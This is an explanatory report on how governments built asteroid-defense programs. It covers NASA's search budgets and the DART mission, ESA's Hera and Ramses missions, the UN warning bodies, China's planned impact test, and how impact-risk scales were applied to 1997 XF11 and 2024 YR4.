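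Brown began by agreeing with skeptics on several points. Members new to the subject would tend to doubt it, no asteroid had ever killed any of their "friends, relatives, or constituents", and a very big one had probably not struck for hundreds of thousands of years. Brown then presented the hearing as routine work, since Congress has a duty to oversee whatever affects citizens' health and welfare, and oversight might push the administration to act. Scientists no longer asked whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth again, only when. Brown asked mostly for information, because a search would "remove the guesswork" and leave years to deflect anything dangerous. Brown mentioned mass extinction only at the end, as something people might one day be proud of having prevented.

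It also helped that the plan was modest. It called for conventional telescopes and no weapons, and the workshop's members stressed that they were not discussing a quick-response defense system. Chapman similarly argued that a better search was worth its cost but keeping defenses ready on the launch pad was not, and that many other hazards, mostly medical, accidental or related to war, deserved more urgent attention. This concession, a rare one for an advocate, left skeptics with less to attack, but it may also have made it easier for budget officials to put asteroids last.

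These arguments kept the subject alive in one committee but won it few allies elsewhere. Testifying again in 2002, Morrison recalled that ten years earlier the subject had very little recognition or support outside the committee (SpaceRef, 2002). Chapman writes that a former head of space science at NASA deliberately played down the topic, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took no serious interest in it.

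### A comet strikes Jupiter

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched. Nobody on Earth was in danger, but the collision had high signal value because it showed that large impacts still happen. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, Landis, Johnson and Fast credit it with giving "significant impetus" to the search program that NASA later set up. Brown's committee responded to the collision with an amendment to the House version of NASA's next authorization bill. The amendment called on NASA to catalogue, within ten years and as far as practicable, every comet and asteroid over 1 km whose orbit crosses the Earth's.

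Funding came much more slowly. A working group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, planned the search, and NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* estimated that only about 7 percent of large objects had been discovered. In May 1998 the House held another hearing, which *Asteroids* (1998) summarizes. Carl Pilcher of NASA testified that the agency had doubled its search budget, to $3 million a year. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory said the funding was still a third to a half too low. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican who chaired the hearing, complained that NASA had no trouble finding $50 million for the vice president's project to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms, but could not find a few million for asteroids.

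Chapman showed the members a chart of the risk of dying from various causes. One member noticed that an American's chance of dying in an asteroid impact was the same as in an airplane crash, 1 in 20,000. The asteroid figure is a long-run average. If an impact every 400,000 years killed a quarter of humanity, for example, each person's risk would be 1 in 1.6 million a year, or 1 in 20,000 over 80 years. But the two risks are very different politically, because air crashes kill people in most years, while large asteroids would kill nobody for hundreds of thousands of years and then perhaps more than a billion people at once.

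The issue received unusual publicity that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* linked the hearing to greater public awareness after a brief false alarm in March about asteroid 1997 XF11. Two blockbuster films about impacts also came out over the summer. Even so, one member, Ralph Hall, thought the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action.

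At the hearing, NASA committed to finding 90 percent of NEOs over 1 km within a decade. Landis and colleagues describe this goal as a directive from Congress, while Pilcher presented it as an objective in NASA's own strategic plan. NASA pursued it without the Spaceguard network. The new program could not afford to build telescopes, so it paid to modify old ones that were little used. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for instance, ran two 1-meter telescopes in New Mexico for the search from 1998 to 2013.

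The survey was past the halfway mark by 2002 and reached 90 percent at the end of 2010, about two years late. The Spaceguard workshop had expected its much more expensive network to take 25 years to reach 90 percent. Improved technology probably explains part of the difference, since Canavan had already testified in 1998 that it was raising the rate of discovery. Still, a few million dollars a year was enough to reach a narrow, numerical goal, at least for the largest asteroids.

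### A law without a budget

In 2005 Congress set NASA a much harder goal. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act required the agency to detect 90 percent of NEOs at least 140 meters across by 2020. This was harder because smaller objects are fainter and far more numerous than large ones. The act also made detecting such objects and warning of them part of NASA's purposes under federal law. An asteroid 140 meters across would not threaten civilization, but the Spaceguard workshop had warned that objects between 100 meters and 1 km could do more local damage than a large nuclear weapon.

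The act came with no money. Over the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). That was about 0.02 percent of the agency's spending and less than its headquarters employees spent on travel. By September 2014, NASA had found only about 24 percent of the objects, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA missed the 2020 deadline. Congress responded in 2022 by telling the agency to give priority to a new space telescope and to report every year until it has found 90 percent of them.

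Unlike the earlier requests for studies, the law set a numerical target and a deadline, and it named a responsible agency. But the number of telescopes NASA could pay for depended on its annual budget, which for years barely reflected the law's requirements.

### Where the money came from

Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, has compiled NASA's spending on planetary defense. The table shows the figures in millions of dollars by U.S. fiscal year, which begins the previous October. DART is a spacecraft NASA built to test whether it could deflect an asteroid.

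| Fiscal year | White House request | Actual budget | Part for DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

The planetary defense budget grew about fortyfold in ten years, to roughly $150 million. In 2023, after DART had flown, it was still $135.5 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. That was about 8 percent of the combined budget of NASA's four planetary science offices, so planetary defense remained a small part of the agency's work.

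Dreier's explanation for this growth begins with NASA's plans for astronauts. Concern about asteroids cannot explain it, Dreier argues, because everyone already knew in 2005 that a big impact would be a disaster. In 2009 a review panel convened by the Obama administration called the existing program to return people to the Moon "unsustainable" and suggested a more flexible path, which could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. Months later the White House proposed to cancel the Moon program and increase the asteroid search fivefold. In its budget request, NASA justified the increase partly by saying that asteroids "may be destinations and resources" for exploration.

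The next large increase, in the budget request for 2014, came with the Asteroid Redirect Mission. NASA planned to use a robotic spacecraft to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could explore it. The agency gave the need to find a suitable asteroid as a reason for doubling the search budget.

Dreier links the growth after 2016 to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART. In 2017 the laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to work on next. Congress put money into DART in 2017 and 2018, before NASA formally proposed the mission. This is consistent with the table, which shows that the program received $10 million more than the White House requested in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018. DART accounts for about 86 percent of the increase between 2016 and 2019. Without it, spending rose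 only from $43.6 million to $59 million.

The evidence that Congress and NASA were motivated by human spaceflight is stronger than the evidence that they were motivated by work for the laboratory. NASA states the connection to human spaceflight outright in its budget documents. It also cites a 2010 report on what larger budgets could achieve in finding and deflecting asteroids, by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The documents do not show which reason carried more weight. For the laboratory, Dreier infers Congress's motive from the timing and from who would get the work, and calls it only likely. Members of Congress may also have thought that a deflection test was a good idea.

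### Did Chelyabinsk make the difference?

On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 18 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. The blast blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. The search budget doubled in fiscal year 2014, but Dreier points out that the White House had already settled on the $40 million request when the asteroid exploded, so even a focusing event this strong did not prompt the request.

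Congress approved the 2014 budget after the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion could still have helped the program get the full amount requested. But the program had also received the full amount in 2012 and 2013, before the explosion, after getting only $7.8 million of the $20.8 million requested in 2011. The 2015 request is a better test of the explosion's effect because the White House prepared it afterward. It was for $40 million, slightly less than the year before.

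The immediate reaction in Congress was also modest. EarthSky's *NASA on asteroid defense* (2013) covered a House hearing in March 2013, where members learned that automatic budget cuts would affect the search. NASA estimated that finding all the potentially threatening objects would take nearly 20 years at the existing level of funding. The solution all the lawmakers seemed to like was to get help from other countries and amateur astronomers.

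*A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), which NASA published, gives focusing events a larger role. It presents NASA's 2016 decision to formally take on planetary defense as following Chelyabinsk and reflecting growing concern about impacts. Landis and colleagues similarly stress Shoemaker-Levy 9.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly explain different things. Several new duties followed sudden events. The near miss of 1989 led to the first studies, and the comet of 1994 led to the demand for a ten-year catalogue. Neither brought much money, and NASA was spending only $3 million a year on the search four years after the comet hit Jupiter. The large budget increases came when the search was useful for something else that politicians or NASA already wanted. The evidence for this pattern is a handful of decisions in one country,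 and the 2005 law does not fit it well because no comparable event came just before it. Chelyabinsk may also have protected the program from cuts, which the budget figures could not show.

### An office and a deflection test

NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office funds the search for near-Earth objects, issues warnings about possible impacts, and leads coordination of the US government's plans for responding to one. In September 2014 the agency's inspector general had found a single program executive in charge of a loose collection of research activities, and recommended a formal program. NASA officials used this recommendation to justify creating the office. It was a more direct cause than the Chelyabinsk meteor, which may have made the idea easier to accept.

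In fiscal year 2018 NASA also renamed its near-Earth object budget line "Planetary Defense" and made it a major program, on the same level as Mars exploration. Dreier considers it equally important that NASA gave planetary defense its own line of space missions, so that one spacecraft could follow another.

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first of these missions. The spacecraft launched in November 2021 and deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, on September 26, 2022. This target made the result easy to measure, because a small push changes a lone asteroid's path around the Sun too slightly to detect easily, while a change in the time Dimorphos takes to orbit Didymos shows up within weeks. The impact shortened each orbit by 32 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. NASA had set a minimum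 change of 73 seconds for the test to count as a success.

NASA has tested a defense against asteroids, which is unusual for a danger this rare, but the test covered only one method, hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft. Engineers have also proposed nuclear explosions and slow methods, such as using a spacecraft's gravity to pull an asteroid off course, but NASA has not demonstrated either. Deflection also depends on finding the asteroid years in advance, because a small change in its speed takes that long to move it far enough to miss the Earth.

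### The unfinished search

By April 2025, NASA had found about 45 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across, though the law had required it to find 90 percent by 2020. The share found had risen by 21 percentage points since September 2014, or about 2 points a year. At that pace, NASA would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s.

To speed up the search, NASA plans to use NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. Telescopes on the ground look for reflected sunlight, and they struggle to see asteroids that are very dark or appear close to the Sun. Asteroids warmed by the Sun also give off infrared light, which a telescope in space can detect without the Earth's atmosphere blocking part of it. NASA requires the mission to find two thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 meters within five years, and hopes to complete the 90 percent survey within 10 to 12 years.

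Landis and colleagues note that NASA did not select an earlier version of the telescope in a 2015 competition for science missions. The inspector general's auditors cite a group of asteroid scientists who blamed such setbacks on their own community's tendency to value applied work less than exploration. A telescope designed to protect people may answer fewer questions about the origins of the solar system than the missions it had to compete with for money. NASA eventually moved the project into planetary defense, where its main purpose was to find hazardous objects.

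Uneven funding then delayed the telescope and raised its cost. The project needed $174.2 million in fiscal year 2023 and received $90 million. When NASA revised the plan in November 2022, the estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and the launch moved from 2026 to no later than June 2028. Since then the schedule has improved. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that House members were told at a hearing in May 2025 that the project was months ahead of its deadline, and that the hearing showed broad support for it in both parties. A year later engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft for a launch no earlier than September 2027, according to *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026), a news item from JPL, which manages the mission. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the spacecraft's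 largest component, was ready. If the launch and the survey go as planned, NASA will meet its 2020 goal in the late 2030s.

The planetary defense office, which runs the program, has a very small staff. In 2025, the inspector general's auditors found one full-time civil servant at headquarters, one contractor and several part-time workers, together equivalent to about three full-time employees. The auditors thought the situation they had criticized in 2014 largely remained, although the office now had far more to do. NASA's policy and strategy office had drafted a study of the problem in July 2023 but never released it, because it expected resistance from senior managers. The planetary defense office proposed its own reorganization two months later, but nobody had acted on the proposal by January 2025.

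Lack of public support does not seem to be the reason. The auditors cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which six in ten Americans said that monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA. The survey compared this work only with NASA's other possible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much asteroids matter to voters at elections. The decisions that matter most to the office come from managers who also have to pay for Mars missions, and from the committees that write NASA's budget.

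NASA agreed fully or in part with all six of the auditors' recommendations, which included stable funding for NEO Surveyor and a proper management structure for the office. But the May 2025 budget projections showed planetary defense funding falling sharply after fiscal year 2027, as work on the telescope ends. From 2028, the projected funding covered only operating NEO Surveyor and continuing the search from the ground, with no money for another spacecraft.

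## How Europe, the United Nations and Asian states built theirs

The American program began when a congressional committee asked NASA for two studies. Elsewhere, the advocates were astronauts and scientists at the United Nations, researchers who lobbied European ministers, and China's state space planners. These programs are newer than NASA's, and most depend on NASA for data or for a mission to join.

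### An inquiry in Britain

Britain took up the question early but did little about it. In January 2000 its science minister set up a task force of three, chaired by the science administrator Harry Atkinson, to advise on near-Earth objects. It reported that September with 14 recommendations. The most expensive was to build a survey telescope with a 3-meter mirror in the southern hemisphere with partners, preferably European ones. The government opened a public information center in Leicester but did not build the telescope. Like the Spaceguard workshop in the United States, the task force produced a sensible plan that no agency had the duty or budget to carry out.

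### Fourteen years at the United Nations

In 1999 a UN conference on space, held in Vienna, called for better coordination of work on near-Earth objects and for efforts to consider a common strategy. Camacho (2014) reports in *Introduction to IAWN and UNCOPUOS* that the UN's forum for space policy, the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, created Action Team 14 in 2001. This group of government and outside experts was to review existing work, find the gaps and propose improvements.

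The Association of Space Explorers, whose members are astronauts and cosmonauts, made the boldest proposal. Its September 2008 report to the team called for a network to analyze information and issue warnings, a group to plan and operate deflection missions, and a group to authorize and oversee them. In its final recommendations, which were to cost the UN nothing, the team kept the network, limited the planning group to giving advice, and left out the authorization group. The team also wanted a panel to help civil defense agencies prepare for an impact, but a working group of governments rejected it.

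The space committee decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. That probably explains why the authorization group disappeared, since it would have had power over other countries' spacecraft. The same rule made it easy to pass a modest plan, because the General Assembly normally adopts without a vote whatever the committee has agreed on.

The action team circulated a draft, the United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2011-2012* (2011), 14 months before the Chelyabinsk meteor, which some accounts credit with starting this work. The meteor exploded on February 15, 2013, during the Vienna session that considered the recommendations, and SpaceNews reported that it was high on the team's agenda that day. At most, the explosion made it awkward for a government to object. In December 2013 the General Assembly welcomed the recommendations, and in 2014 the International Asteroid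 Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) began work.

### Why neither group can order a deflection

The warning network links observatories and other organizations that search for asteroids, track them and tell governments what they find. It had more than 40 signatories by 2023, according to *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 2025), but it receives no UN money. It relies heavily on the NASA-funded Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects observations from around the world.

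The planning group consists mainly of space agencies. SMPAG's *Terms of Reference* (2019) allow it to recommend research, compare ways of deflecting an asteroid, and work out how long each would take. If the warning network reported a credible threat, the planning group would propose missions to the governments able to pay for them and ask those governments to inform the UN committee.

The group's members decide by consensus, and its terms do not oblige them to carry out any activity. Each member pays for its own work. According to Johnson, the group meets only twice a year, for a few days each time. It owns no spacecraft, so even a unanimous recommendation would only be a request to the few governments that have suitable rockets.

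### Europe's repeated applications

The European Space Agency (ESA) answers to 23 member states, whose ministers meet every three years to choose which programs to fund. *Look up*, an article from the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency, describes how ESA handled proposals for asteroid missions. About 20 years ago ESA shelved Don Quijote, a deflection mission with two spacecraft, for lack of money. In 2016 ministers turned down AIM, a spacecraft that would have launched at the same time as NASA's DART, although more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and astronauts, had signed a letter supporting it. In 2019 they accepted Hera, which would inspect DART's target after the impact.

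Patrick Michel, the French planetary scientist who leads Hera's science team, compares the process to an election in which "you never know what will convince a guy to vote for you". He concludes that advocates have to keep coming back. That matches the American experience, but it also means a mission's timing can depend as much on ministers' moods as on the hazard.

Between these votes ESA built a permanent organization. It began organized work on near-Earth objects in 2009, as part of a program that also covered space weather and orbiting debris, and opened a coordination center near Rome in 2013. A Planetary Defence Office now runs the work within the agency's Space Safety program. In November 2025 ministers gave that program €955 million for three years, 30 percent more than before and more than ESA had requested, according to ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025).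 This was about 4 percent of the €22.3 billion announced for the whole agency (ESA, 2025). The program's money also pays for a solar storm monitor and debris removal, so the total doesn't measure Europe's spending on asteroids. It includes enough to finish a second Flyeye, a telescope designed to scan the sky for asteroids automatically.

The head of the program, Holger Krag, called the vote a signal of commitment to "European autonomy in space safety" at a time of geopolitical uncertainty. ESA also promoted the program as a way to make Europe's space industry more competitive. As in the United States, asteroid defense was easier to fund when it also served another political goal.

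### Hera at Dimorphos

Hera launched in 2024 and arrived in November 2026. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that DART left a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos, the 151-meter asteroid it hit, so one side looks flattened. The far side appears unaffected. Dimorphos used to keep the same face toward Didymos, as the Moon does toward the Earth, but now it tumbles. Nobody had expected the hundreds of boulders, some as small as a football, that are moving around the two asteroids.

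These details matter because DART moved Dimorphos further than models had predicted. Part of the push came from rock and dust flying off the asteroid, which drove it the other way, much as exhaust drives a rocket. The size of this extra push depends on the asteroid's structure, so engineers need to know what Dimorphos is like inside before they can apply the result to a different asteroid. According to Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, Hera will move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, whose tasks include studying the interior. The boulders may affect how the team manages the approach. If ministers had funded AIM in 2016, Europe could have had a spacecraft there at the time of the impact, four years before Hera.

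### Ramses, Apophis and Japan

On April 13, 2029, the asteroid Apophis, about 375 meters across, will pass within 32,000 km of the Earth without hitting it. ESA's next mission, Ramses, will fly alongside Apophis to observe how the Earth's gravity affects it. These observations should help engineers predict how asteroids respond to a push.

Because the date of the Apophis flyby is fixed, ESA started work on its Ramses mission early, giving OHB Italia a €63 million contract from existing funds more than a year before ministers approved the mission in November 2025. A second contract, for €81.2 million, followed in February 2026, as European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards OHB a €81.2 Million Contract for Ramses Asteroid Probe* (2026) reports. In September 2026 engineers switched on the spacecraft's electronics for the first time. To save time, teams in Italy and Germany are building its two halves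 separately and will join them in spring 2027, according to ESA (2026). Ramses has to launch in spring 2028 to reach Apophis before the flyby. ESA also regards the tight schedule as practice for an emergency in which a spacecraft might have to inspect a dangerous asteroid at short notice.

Japan is supplying the rocket, the solar panels and an infrared camera like the one it built for Hera. Its space agency came to planetary defense through science. The agency's Hayabusa2 mission set off an explosive impact on an asteroid, partly to collect material from below the surface, and the large crater it left showed how hard such effects are to predict. Michel thinks support from an agency with this experience helped persuade the European ministers. Japan also had a practical reason to join, because its own asteroid probe, DESTINY+, had lost its launch vehicle after a failed ground test of a smaller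 rocket. The probe will now share the launch with Ramses and fly past Apophis first.

### China's plan for a harder test

China's government said in a 2021 white paper on space that it would "study plans for building a near-earth object defense system" and improve monitoring, cataloguing and early warning. Chinese researchers have since proposed a deflection test. *Why China is crashing a spacecraft into asteroid 2015 XF261* (The News International, 2026) gives 2030 as the latest date for the impact. However, *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes the mission as still under study, so the date is probably a goal rather than a commitment.

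*China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* (Ling, 2026) reports that the target would be about 30 meters across and that the spacecraft would hit it at 9 km per second, nearly 50 percent faster than DART. Dimorphos, the asteroid DART hit, is about five times as wide, so at equal density it has about 130 times the mass. A spacecraft as heavy as DART would therefore change the smaller asteroid's speed by almost 200 times as much, even without the extra push from rock thrown off by the impact. The collision might also break the asteroid apart, which the Chinese researchers want to study as well.

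Sun's sources consider this test closer to a real threat than DART was. They have a point, since a dangerous asteroid is likely to be small, and astronomers may know little about it when they find it. By July 2026 astronomers had recorded only 74 observations of 2015 XF261, which makes it harder to hit and its change in position after the impact harder to measure.

### What the programs share

The table compares the programs on the same points.

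| Program | Who pressed for it | Main argument or occasion | Legal basis and money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Engineers, then a House committee | Near miss of 1989; later, plans for astronauts | 2005 law with a search target; $135.5 million in 2023 | Search under half complete in 2025; one deflection method tested |
| UN groups | Scientists and astronauts | Coordination among countries | Nonbinding resolution; no UN money | Warnings and advice |
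| ESA | Scientists and agency staff | Work with NASA; European autonomy | Ministers' votes; a share of €955 million over three years | Hera at Dimorphos; Ramses under construction |
| Japan | Its space agency | Asteroid science; partnership with ESA | Agency approval of each mission | Instruments on Hera; rocket for Ramses |
| China | State space planners | Defense and monitoring capability | 2021 white paper | Impact test under study |

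In every case, small groups of specialists, rather than a frightened public, spent years asking for a program. Governments usually agreed to studies or meetings before they paid for spacecraft. The five cases are weaker evidence for a general pattern than their number suggests, because they are not independent. Hera exists because of DART, and Japan's largest contributions are to European missions.

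The clearest difference is that the 2005 American law set a target for finding asteroids, which auditors could measure NASA against. ESA has been better at getting money for particular missions, but its ministers have not set a comparable legal target, so it has no deadline.

### The unsettled law of deflection

Johnson concludes that international law is inadequate for a real asteroid threat because it leaves states' roles, rights and responsibilities unclear. Nuclear deflection is the hardest case. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, although China and France never joined it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space, but it is debatable whether this covers a device sent straight to an asteroid. The UN Security Council could probably authorize an explosion despite these treaties, but any of its five permanent members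 could veto the decision. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but such a resolution would not be binding.

Liability could discourage a country from helping to deflect an asteroid. At first, astronomers could predict only a corridor, perhaps thousands of kilometers long, in which the asteroid might land. A push that was too weak could move the impact along that corridor to a country that would otherwise have been safe. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage the spacecraft causes on the ground. The convention does not make clear whether this includes damage from an asteroid that the spacecraft has diverted, but a state that did nothing would not face that claim.

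The planning group has had a legal working group since 2016, but SMPAG's *Terms of Reference* (2023) for the working group allow it only to advise. In an emergency, the decision would probably fall to whichever governments had a spacecraft ready. Johnson expects them to feel pressure both to wait for better data and to do something bold at once to reassure their citizens. Waiting would make the asteroid harder to deflect.

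## How a number sets off an asteroid alarm

Governments can't decide whether to deflect an asteroid until astronomers warn them, and at first the warning is only a probability. In 1998 astronomers had no agreed way to check or announce that probability, and their first widely reported warning was withdrawn after a day.

### The 1997 XF11 affair

On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11, about a mile wide, would pass some 46,000 km from Earth in October 2028. He wrote in a note to the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Other astronomers calculated from the published figures that the chance must be at least 1 in 1,000, and the story made headlines around the world.

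Marsden had not asked anyone else to check the calculation, according to Chapman's *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999). Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) requested the data, and within 15 minutes of receiving it Chodas confirmed that the chance of an impact in 2028 was effectively zero. The asteroid's possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide, and the whole strip missed the Earth. Marsden stood by the warning until the next day, when a JPL astronomer found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. The photographs changed the predicted miss distance to 950,000 km, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

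Many accounts credited the old photographs with ending the scare. Chapman argues that data from December 1997 were already enough to rule out an impact in 2028. Nobody had done the calculation because JPL's specialists had no funding to check new asteroids for future impacts. Chapman was not a neutral observer. He had phoned Marsden during the affair to urge a comparison with JPL's results, and Marsden disputed this version of events. But a researcher in Helsinki, using different methods, also found that the chance of an impact in 2028 had been practically zero.

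The next case drew the opposite complaint. In early 1999, Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that asteroid 1999 AN10 had about a 1-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He asked colleagues to check the work, gave them two weeks, and then posted the paper on a website without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum found it there and alleged a cover-up.

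That June, at an international workshop in Turin, Milani covered a slide describing another asteroid and asked the participants to agree on rules before seeing it. They drafted criteria for which predictions needed peer review before an announcement. The asteroid was a couple of hundred meters wide and had less than a 1-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth, so it needed no review, and Milani uncovered the slide.

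### The Torino Scale

The Torino Scale, which Richard Binzel of MIT created in 1999, gives the public a single number from 0 to 10 for each possible asteroid impact. The number combines the probability of the impact with the energy it would release. Level 0 means the asteroid will almost certainly miss or is too small to do damage, and level 10 means a certain collision that would cause a global climatic catastrophe. An asteroid under 100 meters wide stays at level 0 until its chance of impact reaches 1 in 1,000, according to EarthSky. Level 3 requires at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

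In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) proposed the Palermo Scale to give astronomers a more precise measure than the Torino Scale. They pointed out that the Torino level is the same whether the impact is 90 days or 90 years away. Two nearly identical cases can also look quite different because they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between levels.

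### The Palermo Scale, worked for one asteroid

The Palermo Scale compares a possible impact with the risk that the Earth faces anyway:

P = log₁₀[p / (f × T)]

Here p is the probability that the asteroid will hit on the date in question, T is the number of years until then, and f is the yearly chance that any asteroid or comet will hit with at least as much energy. Chesley and colleagues estimate f as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. Multiplying f by T gives the background chance of an equal or larger impact before the date. Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional point means ten times the threat. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, −2 means 1 percent as threatening, and +1 means ten times as threatening.

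Using the data available in March 1998, Chesley and colleagues give XF11 a total score of −0.34 on the scale, or nearly half the background risk. The score comes from possible impacts between 2039 and 2048, with a combined chance of about 1 in 38,000. Astronomers had not yet calculated those impacts when the public heard about one in 2028 that was impossible.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 caused the most serious alarm in 20 years, and NASA's review supplies most of the numbers for the formula. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives a peak probability of 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025, for an impact on December 22, 2032, so p is 0.031 and T is 7.84 years. NASA estimated early on that the asteroid was about 56 meters wide, and it would have hit at 17 km per second. At the standard density that Chesley and colleagues use, 2.6 grams per cubic centimeter, a sphere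 of that size has a mass of about 240 million kg. Its kinetic energy, half the mass times the speed squared, would be 3.5 × 10^16 joules, or about 8.2 megatons.

The background rate f is therefore 0.03 × 8.2^(−0.8), or 0.0056 a year, which is about one such impact every 180 years. Over 7.84 years the background chance is 0.044. Dividing 0.031 by 0.044 gives about 0.7, and the logarithm of that is −0.15. By this measure, 2024 YR4 at its peak was slightly less threatening than the background risk from all other objects.

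That is probably too reassuring, because the formula's background rate comes from a 1994 estimate that relied largely on craters on the Moon. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), slides that Davide Farnocchia of JPL showed to the International Asteroid Warning Network, an asteroid of this size hits the Earth only about once every 5,000 years. At that rate, the risk from 2024 YR4 was about 20 times the background risk, and the score would be +1.3. The Palermo Scale is more useful for ranking asteroids than for judging how worried to be.

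### From discovery to the 1 percent threshold

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. Within hours, observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan had confirmed it, including an independent astronomer with a 26-centimeter telescope. JPL, ESA and NEODyS in Italy calculate impact risks separately, and all three found a roughly 0.05 percent chance of impact in 2032. By December 30 the asteroid was at level 1 on the Torino Scale. Two or three asteroids a year reach that level, and most drop back to 0 within days.

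Astronomers missed the best chance to settle the question early. Radar measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The operators of NASA's Goldstone radar in California would have had to act by December 29, before anyone knew the asteroid mattered. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have observed the asteroid until about January 2. Borzych reports that Arecibo alone could have reached in a week the precision that took optical telescopes months.

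The probability kept rising through January. Wildfires closed JPL on January 8, and Farnocchia continued the calculations from home in Idaho. On January 27 the three centers agreed that the probability had passed 1 percent, which put the asteroid at level 3.

Several rules written years earlier now applied, including a 2017 NASA policy directive that required the Planetary Defense Coordination Office to notify the agency's leaders and other parts of the government. On the evening of January 28, the office sent messages that included the sentence "This is not an exercise" to NASA's acting administrator, the White House science office, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Space Force and the State Department.

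The warning network must issue a warning when an object more than 10 meters wide has a greater than 1 percent chance of impact. On January 29 it notified the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, its first such notice outside an exercise. The UN office informed member states the next day. Governments around the world therefore had an official warning three days after the centers agreed on a number, and no one had to persuade ministers to discuss asteroids first.

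The planning group's guidelines call for planning possible missions when an asteroid over 50 meters wide has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met all three conditions, but on February 5 the group decided it was too early to recommend a mission and planned to reconsider around the end of April. The guidelines are only recommendations, and waiting for better data did little harm at that stage. Waiting would have done more harm if the asteroid had faded from view with the risk unresolved, since telescopes on the ground could not see it again until 2028. NASA engineers who studied the options found that a spacecraft would have had to launch in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid in early 2027, and that current technology does not allow a mission that fast.

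### The peak and the all-clear

Observations paused around February 12 because the full moon made the sky too bright. On February 18, JPL added one new measurement from each of two telescopes, and its estimate of the impact probability reached 3.1 percent. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls this the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA's estimate was 2.8 percent and NEODyS's was 2.3 percent.

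A day later, the chance of impact had halved. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* credits observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile. The chance fell well below 1 percent on February 20, and IAWN (2025) ended the alert on February 24, when it stood at 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000. By then, more than 60 observatories had contributed observations.

### Apophis, twenty years earlier

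The only comparable alarm came in December 2004, when astronomers gave the newly discovered asteroid Apophis a 2.7 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. They soon ruled that impact out. The peak probability was slightly lower than for 2024 YR4, but Apophis is about six times as wide and would release far more energy. According to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino Scale and 1.10 on the Palermo Scale, or more than 12 times the background risk.

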